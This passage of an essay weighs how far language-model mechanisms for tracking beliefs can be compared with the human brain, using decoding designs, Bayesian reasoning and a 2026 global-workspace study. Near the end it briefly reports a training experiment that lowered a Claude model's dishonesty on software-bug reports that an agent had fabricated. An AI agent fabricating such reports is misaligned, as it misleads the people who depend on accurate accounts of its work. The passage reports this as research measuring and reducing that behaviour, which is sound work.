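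Models and brains also differ in how they access earlier information, which affects what researchers should look for. A language model keeps its activity at every earlier word available, so it can go back to "drawer" whenever the question requires. A person has to keep the place in mind or recall it. There is some evidence that single neurons can reactivate earlier information. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports cells that responded to a particular noun and became active again when a pronoun referred to it. Recalling who "she" refers to is much simpler than recalling what Nadia saw, but the finding makes the second after the symbol a reasonable time to look for similar reactivation.

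### Conditions that need matching

**Wording.** The design uses symbols because questions about belief and reality contain different words. Each view should have two symbols, so that researchers can train the decoder on one symbol from each view and test it on the others. Each story should also mention both places equally often, and their order should vary across stories, as in the stories Trott and colleagues gave to language models.

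**Difficulty.** People may find it harder to answer from a character's view when the character is mistaken. In *Brain activity for spontaneous and explicit mentalizing in adults*, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is active in many demanding tasks, responded more to false beliefs than to true ones. True-belief and false-belief trials can be matched for difficulty, though. Jamali and colleagues found almost no difference between them on behavioural measures of difficulty (p = 0.96). Researchers would also have to match questions about belief with questions about reality.

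**Attention and inhibition.** If the questions came in blocks, a patient could ignore the real location for several minutes at a time. Mixing them at random forces the patient to track both locations until the symbol appears. The patient must still suppress one location when the two differ, and Isoda and Noritake list such suppression among the other functions of the dorsomedial frontal cortex. Comparing beliefs with outdated photographs helps control for this, as it does in the standard localizer.

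The patient also believes what is really the case in the story, so a difference between belief and reality could be a difference between someone else's view and the patient's own. Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues varied which information participants shared with others and which only they had in *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex* (2021). They found that the medial frontal cortex seems important for using the private information flexibly. In the keys story, researchers could add questions about Tom, who moved the keys and knows where they are. His view matches reality but still belongs to someone else.

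### How many trials it would take

Suppose that a patient completes 76 independent trials, the number that researchers adapted from the Boston patients' task for the 2023 comparison with language models. If the decoder is guessing, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{76}} \approx 0.057,$$

or 5.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 11 points, so any accuracy between 39% and 61% is compatible with guessing.

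The test in the first row of the table would be even less precise, because only the reality questions count as test trials. If they make up half of the 76 trials, the margin grows to 16 points. The researchers could also train on reality and test on belief, then average the two results, but these wouldn't be independent because the same trials would be used for both training and testing.

The effect is unlikely to be large. When Jamali and colleagues decoded what characters believed, accuracy was only 64%. If a decoder in the new experiment also reached 64% on Nadia's beliefs and was just as accurate on reality, the experiment would detect the effect less than half the time with 38 test trials, and four times out of five with about 100.

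Showing that a decoder doesn't carry over takes more data, because the researchers would have to show that its accuracy is lower on reality than on beliefs, here 50% versus 64%. With 76 test trials of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points, larger than the 14-point difference. With 384 of each, the margin falls to about 7 points. At ten seconds per story and question, those 768 trials would take a little over two hours without breaks.

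Combining neurons from different patients, as Jamali and colleagues did, can strengthen the signal in each trial, but it doesn't add trials. Recordings also drift, so trials recorded close together aren't fully independent, and the real margins would be somewhat wider than these.

### Where the recordings could come from

Researchers could first try a rough version of this test on the existing recordings from Boston. If the belief trials and the photograph trials involve enough of the same kinds of object, they could train a decoder on one set and test it on the other. But the decoder might again only be detecting the answers patients were about to give.

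An operation is too short for new recordings over hundreds of trials. People with epilepsy are better candidates because some have electrodes in place for days while doctors look for the source of their seizures. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), researchers recorded single neurons in neurosurgical patients' hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex, and studied how the neurons' combined activity was organised during a task. They asked a question close to the one here, whether a population of neurons represents something in a form that carries over to new cases. An abstract from the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) reports representations of that form in the prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus of monkeys.

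The medial frontal cortex is also a sensible place to look for something like a router. In a dissertation on how people switch between tasks, Courellis (2025) reports that some medial frontal neurons represent the current context, and that their state immediately after an instruction predicts how much switching hurts a person's performance. If similar neurons select between Nadia's view and reality, answers should be slower when the signal after the symbol is weak, and should tend to come from the wrong view when the signal represents that view. This link would be more informative than decoding the requested view, which is likely to succeed anyway.

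Another candidate is the left TPJ. Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues (2013), in *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, found that both tasks activate its upper part, but found no such overlap in the right TPJ. A region that handles any difference in perspective would be a plausible place for a router that isn't specific to beliefs. But the TPJ recordings so far come from electrodes that each combine signals from thousands of cells. These recordings might show which view the patient is using, but probably not whether the keys are in the drawer.

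Brain scans could cover both regions at once and allow far more participants and trials. They are too slow to show whether the decoder works early or late in a one-second delay, so they couldn't answer the question in the first row of the table. They could still test whether a pattern learned from beliefs carries over to photographs.

### What to decide before seeing the data

If the researchers try several brain areas, many time windows and different decoders, some combination will probably favour the slot account by chance. They should therefore choose one area, one early time window and one decoder for the main test, and publish these choices along with the number of trials and the rules for excluding neurons or patients.

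They should also decide in advance how much transfer counts. Suppose again that the decoder reaches 64% on Nadia's beliefs, 14 points above guessing. Steele and colleagues measured a transfer of 0.87 to 0.95 for the slot, which here would mean 62% or 63% accuracy on reality. Their 30% limit for separate routers would mean about 54%. Results between 54% and 62% should probably count as undecided. If the decoder can't read Nadia's beliefs, its failure on reality is not evidence for or against either account.

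### A shared code is not a shared circuit

If, from the earliest moment, the decoder also works for reality and for photographs, this would be evidence that people, like the models, represent a place in the same form regardless of whose view it belongs to. The model and the brain would then have a similar representation, organised in a similar way.

Even that would be modest support for the model as a guide to the brain, because many neuroscientists would have expected it without any language model. "The drawer" is the same drawer in Nadia's mind and in reality, and representing it twice in different forms would be wasteful, so a failure to carry over would be more surprising.

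It would also leave open which algorithm people use. Someone could keep a separate record of what Nadia has seen and still represent each place in that record the same way they represent that place elsewhere. The decoder would then transfer even though the person has something much like a belief store. Ruling this out would require recordings during the story as well.

The circuit is even harder to test in people. In the models, the router acts through a few attention heads in the late layers, which the brain does not have. The electrodes would not show which cells select the view or how they reach the cells that represent the place. Lindsay likewise argues that artificial networks in general are most useful for explaining how populations of neurons represent and transform information, and that findings in them give only indirect support for a mechanism in the brain.

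The decoder also would not show that the patient uses the information it decodes. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity in much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025) treats an explanation of a computation as a kind of causal explanation, which has to answer questions about what would happen if things were different. For the router, one such question is whether stimulating a patient's medial frontal cortex just after the symbol would make them answer from reality when they should answer from Nadia's view, while they still keep track of both places.

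A positive result would also need careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches that, when suddenly silenced, leaves the birds unable to sing properly, although birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden loss also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's signals. Stimulation that disturbs a patient's answers could similarly act through cells away from the electrode.

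## How gaps in neuroscience limit claims of human-like cognition

Until somebody runs an experiment of that kind, anyone who says that a language model tracks Nadia's belief as people do, or that it does so differently, is comparing a partly understood mechanism with one that nobody has found. Either claim could be right, but many of the available tests could easily give the same result whichever is right.

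### How far a result should move opinion

Suppose a researcher gives even odds that a model and the brain share some mechanism, then tests whether their activity matches. If they share it, the test has a 90% chance of finding a match. But a model with a different mechanism has a 70% chance of matching too, perhaps because both systems respond to the length of a sentence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shared mechanism after a match is

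$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.56 .$$

The match has raised her confidence from 50% to 56%. If a model without the mechanism had only a 20% chance of matching, her confidence would have risen to 82%. The table also shows how confident she should be if the test finds no match. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Kind of test | Chance of a match if they share the mechanism | Chance of a match if they don't | Probability of a shared mechanism after a match | Probability after no match |
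|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good measurement, easy to pass for other reasons | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Good measurement, hard to pass for other reasons | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Coarse measurement, hard to pass for other reasons | 40% | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| Coarse measurement that barely separates the two cases | 40% | 35% | 53% | 48% |

Coarse brain measurements weaken negative claims most. In the third row, the test misses a shared mechanism 60% of the time, so after a failure to match, the researcher still puts the probability of a shared mechanism at 43%, close to her starting estimate. With a good measurement, the same failure would have lowered her estimate to 11%. The experiment on Nadia's keys would have the same problem if it had too few trials.

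Five independent matches on the weaker test, in the first row, would raise her confidence from even odds to 78%, less than one match on the test in the second row would. Five brain scores wouldn't be independent if sentence length inflated all of them. Even odds are also a high starting point for a claim about one particular circuit. If she started at 10%, a match on the second test would raise her confidence only to 33%.

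In practice, researchers don't know these percentages. To estimate them, they have to run the test on systems known to have the mechanism and on systems known to lack it. Han and colleagues could do this because they used an artificial network of known design in place of the brain. Nobody can do it for belief reasoning in the human brain. If a researcher knows only that the chance of a match without a shared mechanism is between 20% and 70%, then after a match, her probability that the mechanism is shared could be anywhere from 56% to 82%. Repeating the same test on more people won't narrow that range.

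### From an active region to a mental process

Brain imaging researchers often inferred from activity in a region that people were using the mental process usually linked with it, a practice called reverse inference. In 2006, Russell Poldrack used a database of imaging results to estimate how strong this inference is for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. He found that activity there raises the probability that a task involves language from an assumed 50% to only about 69%, because many other tasks activate the area too.

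A researcher might find that a model's activity predicts activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and conclude that the model reasons about minds. She would be inferring from the TPJ activity that people are reasoning about minds, and from the prediction that the model is doing the same. Either inference can be wrong. TPJ activity may not reflect reasoning about minds, because the region also responds to stories about photographs, and parts of it seem to deal with attention.

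Reverse inference is stronger, though, when the brain region is more selective, and the right TPJ responds much more to people's thoughts than to their bodily sensations or appearance. A model that predicts this difference on new stories therefore provides better evidence than one that only predicts TPJ activity.

### From good prediction to a shared mechanism

In 2023, Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin criticised the next step in the argument on logical grounds. If a model works as the brain does, we can expect its activity to predict the brain's, but it doesn't follow that any model whose activity predicts the brain's works the same way. A quartz watch can predict where the hands of a pendulum clock will be, even though the two keep time by different mechanisms.

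The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on how neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed each other's methods, gives a medical example. L-DOPA eases Parkinson's symptoms by raising dopamine levels, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm could use the headaches to predict which patients will improve. But the headaches don't cause the improvement, so a painkiller should remove them without making the patient's movement worse.

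Almost all empirical science reasons from successful predictions to hypotheses. A successful prediction doesn't prove a hypothesis, but it can be good evidence if rival hypotheses make the predicted result unlikely. Researchers therefore need to find out how well the rivals would have done. If a model of language predicts better on new stories than sentence length, position and word meaning do, that result rules out some of the rivals.

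The essay also proposes checking whether a causal relation still predicts correctly when someone intervenes on the system. Researchers can do this in a model by changing its activity. In the brain, they would have to change the corresponding activity, but for belief reasoning they don't know which activity that is.

### Do hard tasks leave only one solution?

Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as the three procedures for the jar story show. In response, Cao and Yamins argue in the second part of their account of explanatory models (2024) that fewer mechanisms can solve a task as it gets harder, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. They call this the contravariance principle. *Contravariance Theory* proves a version of it, but only for networks close to the smallest size that could do the task.

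If the principle holds for language models, it would make a match more credible before anyone runs a test. The fly networks are a reason for caution, however, because they developed different ways of detecting motion despite having the same wiring and task. Cao and Yamins could reply that detecting motion is only a small part of what a fly's visual system does, and that a harder combination of tasks would have eliminated some of those solutions.

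But if that reply is right, false-belief stories seem to be poor evidence, because they involve only one character, one object and two places, and several procedures could handle them. Predicting the next word across a huge collection of human writing is much harder, so fewer procedures might succeed at it. It also differs from the task human brains face, and is done under different limits.

Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggests that brain and AI researchers should both study puzzles, games and play, which have clear rules but are less artificial than most laboratory tasks. Ba thinks such tasks could narrow down the algorithms that either kind of system might be using. For reasoning about beliefs, a hide-and-seek game in which several players each miss different moves would test the candidate procedures more rigorously than the jar story does.

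### When the tools fail on a known system

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, questioned the popular belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data. They point out that even with huge datasets, nobody could check whether the resulting account of the brain was correct. They therefore tried common neuroscience methods on a classic microprocessor, which engineers understand at every level and on which researchers can do any experiment.

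The chip ran three old video games, including Donkey Kong. When Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time, some were necessary for only one game. These transistors did basic jobs, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to need in the same way, but a researcher who didn't know the chip might have called them "Donkey Kong transistors". The methods found real patterns in the chip's activity but didn't show how it processes information.

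The microprocessor experiment shows that clean results from a lesion can suggest the wrong function, and identifying "belief heads" in a language model could be the same kind of mistake as labelling some transistors "Donkey Kong transistors". It doesn't show that the same methods must fail on brains, because brains differ from the chip. Engineers designed the chip with little redundancy, so losing one transistor can stop everything, while brains lose cells all the time and keep working. Neuroscientists also have decades of evidence that some brain regions specialise.

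There may also be a limit on what experiments can reveal. According to The Transmitter, theoretical results show that fully understanding a network's circuits can, in the worst case, require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. An approximate understanding can be just as hard to reach. Large language models have thousands of attention heads, and testing every combination of just 40 would take about $2^{40}$ tests, roughly a trillion, or about 35 years at a thousand tests per second.

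These are worst-case results, and a trained network may be far more orderly than the worst case. Prakash and colleagues proposed a mechanism and tested its predictions instead of trying every combination. This approach doesn't guarantee that researchers have found everything, since a second mechanism may do the same job in another part of the network.

The essay also describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network. Researchers have changed a model's output in a specific way by altering connections outside the part they had identified as responsible. They can check a doubtful result in a model with any number of further interventions. Neuroscientists who stimulate or silence part of a brain can make the same mistake, but they have far fewer ways to discover it.

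### Does the brain use only a few neurons for this?

Wu and colleagues lowered language models' false-belief scores by disrupting a tiny fraction of their parameters. Neuroscience News' article on the study, *AI Models Form Theory-of-Mind Beliefs*, quotes Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, as saying that for this task "our brains involve only a small subset of neurons". The article says that language models, by contrast, have to activate nearly their whole network for any task, and suggests that they could save energy by becoming more like the brain.

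The article cites no evidence for the statement about neurons. It reprints the study's abstract, which says nothing about how many neurons people use.

None of the methods used to study belief reasoning could show how many neurons it involves. The standard brain-scan comparison subtracts the activity that stories about beliefs and stories about photographs have in common, however many neurons produce it. Jamali and colleagues recorded neurons in one small part of the frontal lobe, and those that didn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones may still have contributed to the participants' answers.

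In 2003, Peter Lennie made a credible argument, based on how much energy neural signals use, that only a small share of the cortex, possibly below 1%, can be highly active at any moment. That limit would apply to any task, so it isn't evidence of a small, specialised group of cells for reasoning about minds.

The comparison also mixes up different quantities. A parameter in a model is closer to the strength of a connection between neurons than to a neuron. And a model may use far more parameters than the few whose disruption does the most damage. A small stroke in the brainstem can leave a person unable to answer any question, but this does not show that people reason about beliefs with the damaged part. Almost any complex system has a few parts whose loss is disastrous, so finding such parts in both models and brains would be little evidence of a shared mechanism.

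Whether models should activate fewer of their parts is a separate engineering question. Researchers can answer it by measuring accuracy and how much computation the models use, even if the brain turns out to use many neurons.

### A global workspace in language models

For the neuron count, the evidence about people was missing. A more careful claim from July 2026 can be compared with a detailed theory of the brain, but neuroscientists disagree about whether that theory is right.

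Global workspace theory is an attempt to explain why people can report and reason about only a little of what their brains process. In this theory, many specialised processors work in parallel, outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that is available to all of them. The neuronal version places much of this workspace in the prefrontal cortex. The theory has many competitors. According to PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 biological theories of consciousness, and a broader count in 2024 reached more than 200.

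Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, looked for something similar in language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began with a method for finding the words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

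where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in that layer at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The result describes how a small change in the layer tends to affect what the model says from then on, averaged over 1,000 texts. The averaging matters because it picks out activity that generally makes a word more likely, and not only in one particular context.

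The researchers then intervened on this activity by replacing a model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and "franc" instead of "peseta" when asked for the country's currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in Spanish. So the representation affected answers that needed flexible reasoning, but not a more automatic skill. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core findings on an open Qwen model.

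Gurnee and colleagues claim that these representations have many of the functional properties of the brain's workspace but only some of its architectural ones. They note that a transformer has no obviously separate input processors and spreads information in a single pass through its layers, whereas the brain uses recurrent loops. They also say that the workspace theory isn't universally accepted, and they take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

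### Testing the brain theory

The best test of the theory so far is an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on the experiment and on what would count against each theory before seeing the results. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested the workspace theory against a rival that places consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers used fMRI with 120 of them, magnetic recordings from outside the head with 102, and implanted electrodes with 34.

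Some results fit the workspace theory. For example, activity in the prefrontal cortex indicated whether someone was looking at a face or an object, even when this didn't matter for the task. But the theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, because the content of the person's experience changes both times. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed both predicted bursts. The analysis could detect this pattern, since it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas.

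The researchers also detected no information in the prefrontal cortex about which particular face or object people saw, and little or none about which way the face or object was facing, although people were clearly aware of both. The rival theory also failed one of its main predictions, because the researchers didn't find the sustained synchronisation it predicted at the back of the cortex.

Supporters of the workspace theory can revise where or when they think the workspace is active and keep the central idea. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tested the proposed biology, not the computational core of either theory. They also had no recordings from single neurons. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about what such measurements can show. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*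 (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further tests in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record and intervene more precisely.

The claim that a language model shares a mechanism with people can't be more probable than the claim that people have that mechanism. If the probability that people have a global workspace is 50%, then the probability that people and a model both have one can't exceed 50%, however good the experiments on the model are. If the probability that the model has one is 80%, and the two questions are independent, then the probability that both do is 40%.

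Gaps in neuroscience don't limit everything that Gurnee and colleagues found. People can report some of the information their brains process but not the rest, and can use the reportable information flexibly, whichever theory explains this. It is therefore safer to claim that models have a similar division than that they produce it with the same architecture. The interventions on the models would also remain valid if neuroscientists abandoned the workspace theory.

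Even the functional similarity needs careful interpretation. The researchers chose representations that make the model likely to say a word, so it should be expected that the model can report them. The other similarities are more informative, to varying degrees. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, point out that this kind of method should tend to find activity with large effects elsewhere in the model. The broad influence of these representations might therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose them.

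Butlin and his co-authors separate three claims. They think there is strong evidence that models have a privileged set of representations. They see signs that these representations form one unified stream, but aren't yet convinced. A full workspace would also need specialised modules that all receive the same information. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found this arrangement, and its existence is still contested even in the human brain.

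### When a loose similarity is enough

A comparison with the brain can help research even if it later turns out to be wrong. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, includes examples from two of the workspace theory's founders. They suggested adapting a test from conditioning studies in which a person has to connect two events across a delay. The researchers gave a model sequences in which the first word determined the last. In preliminary results, disabling the workspace-like representations harmed the model's predictions when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

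The comparison also led to a new way of training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say on reflection should change how it behaves when nobody asks it to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles partway through various tasks. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on reports about software bugs that an agent had fabricated. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they removed the representations of ethical terms that training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the original model.

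This is good evidence that the representations matter in the model. It is much weaker evidence for a human-like workspace, since the same prediction could follow from other accounts of how models reason. Nanda makes a similar distinction in his commentary. He thinks some useful predictions came from the workspace idea, but warns against reading too much into them after the fact. He gives no strong opinion on whether the analogy with the brain holds, and expects the method to help people who audit models either way.

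For some purposes, the mechanism hardly matters. If a tutoring program can reliably work out what a pupil has misunderstood, for the pupils and subjects it will meet, a teacher has little reason to care whether it does so as another teacher would. The mechanism becomes important when somebody wants to go beyond the tested cases, for instance by using human mistakes to predict the program's. It may also matter for moral questions. Butlin and his co-authors think the workspace findings make consciousness in language models modestly more likely, but they remain highly uncertain, partly because models differ from people in many other ways.

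### Wording that fits the evidence

"Human-like" can refer to any of the four grades of similarity, so a careful writer specifies which one. The table contains suggested wording for each grade and for three common situations in which researchers haven't established any of the four.

| What researchers have found | Wording it permits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives people's answers, and makes their mistakes, on matched stories with controls | "The model behaves like people on these tests" | "The model reasons as people do" |
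| The model's activity predicts brain activity on new stories, beyond what simple features predict | "The model and this region draw some of the same distinctions" | "The model has a counterpart of this region" |
| Interventions reveal a step in the model, and human data favour the same step over a named rival | "People probably use this step too" | "The model uses the brain's algorithm" |
| Identified cells and connections correspond to parts of the model, and disabling either has matching effects | "The model and this animal use the same circuit for this behaviour" | "The model works like a brain" |
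| Interventions reveal a mechanism in the model, but nobody has tested it in people | "This is how the model does it, and people might do it this way" | "The model has a brain-like mechanism" |
| The model fits a disputed theory of the brain | "The model has features that this theory attributes to the brain" | "The model has the brain's mechanism" |
| A coarse test finds no match | "This test didn't detect a similarity" | "The model works differently from people" |

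Some claims that models differ from brains can be much firmer. The brain has recurrent loops, while a standard transformer has none within a single pass through its layers, and establishing this doesn't require a theory of belief reasoning. A writer can therefore say that the two have different circuits and still leave open whether they follow the same steps to predict where Nadia will look for her keys.
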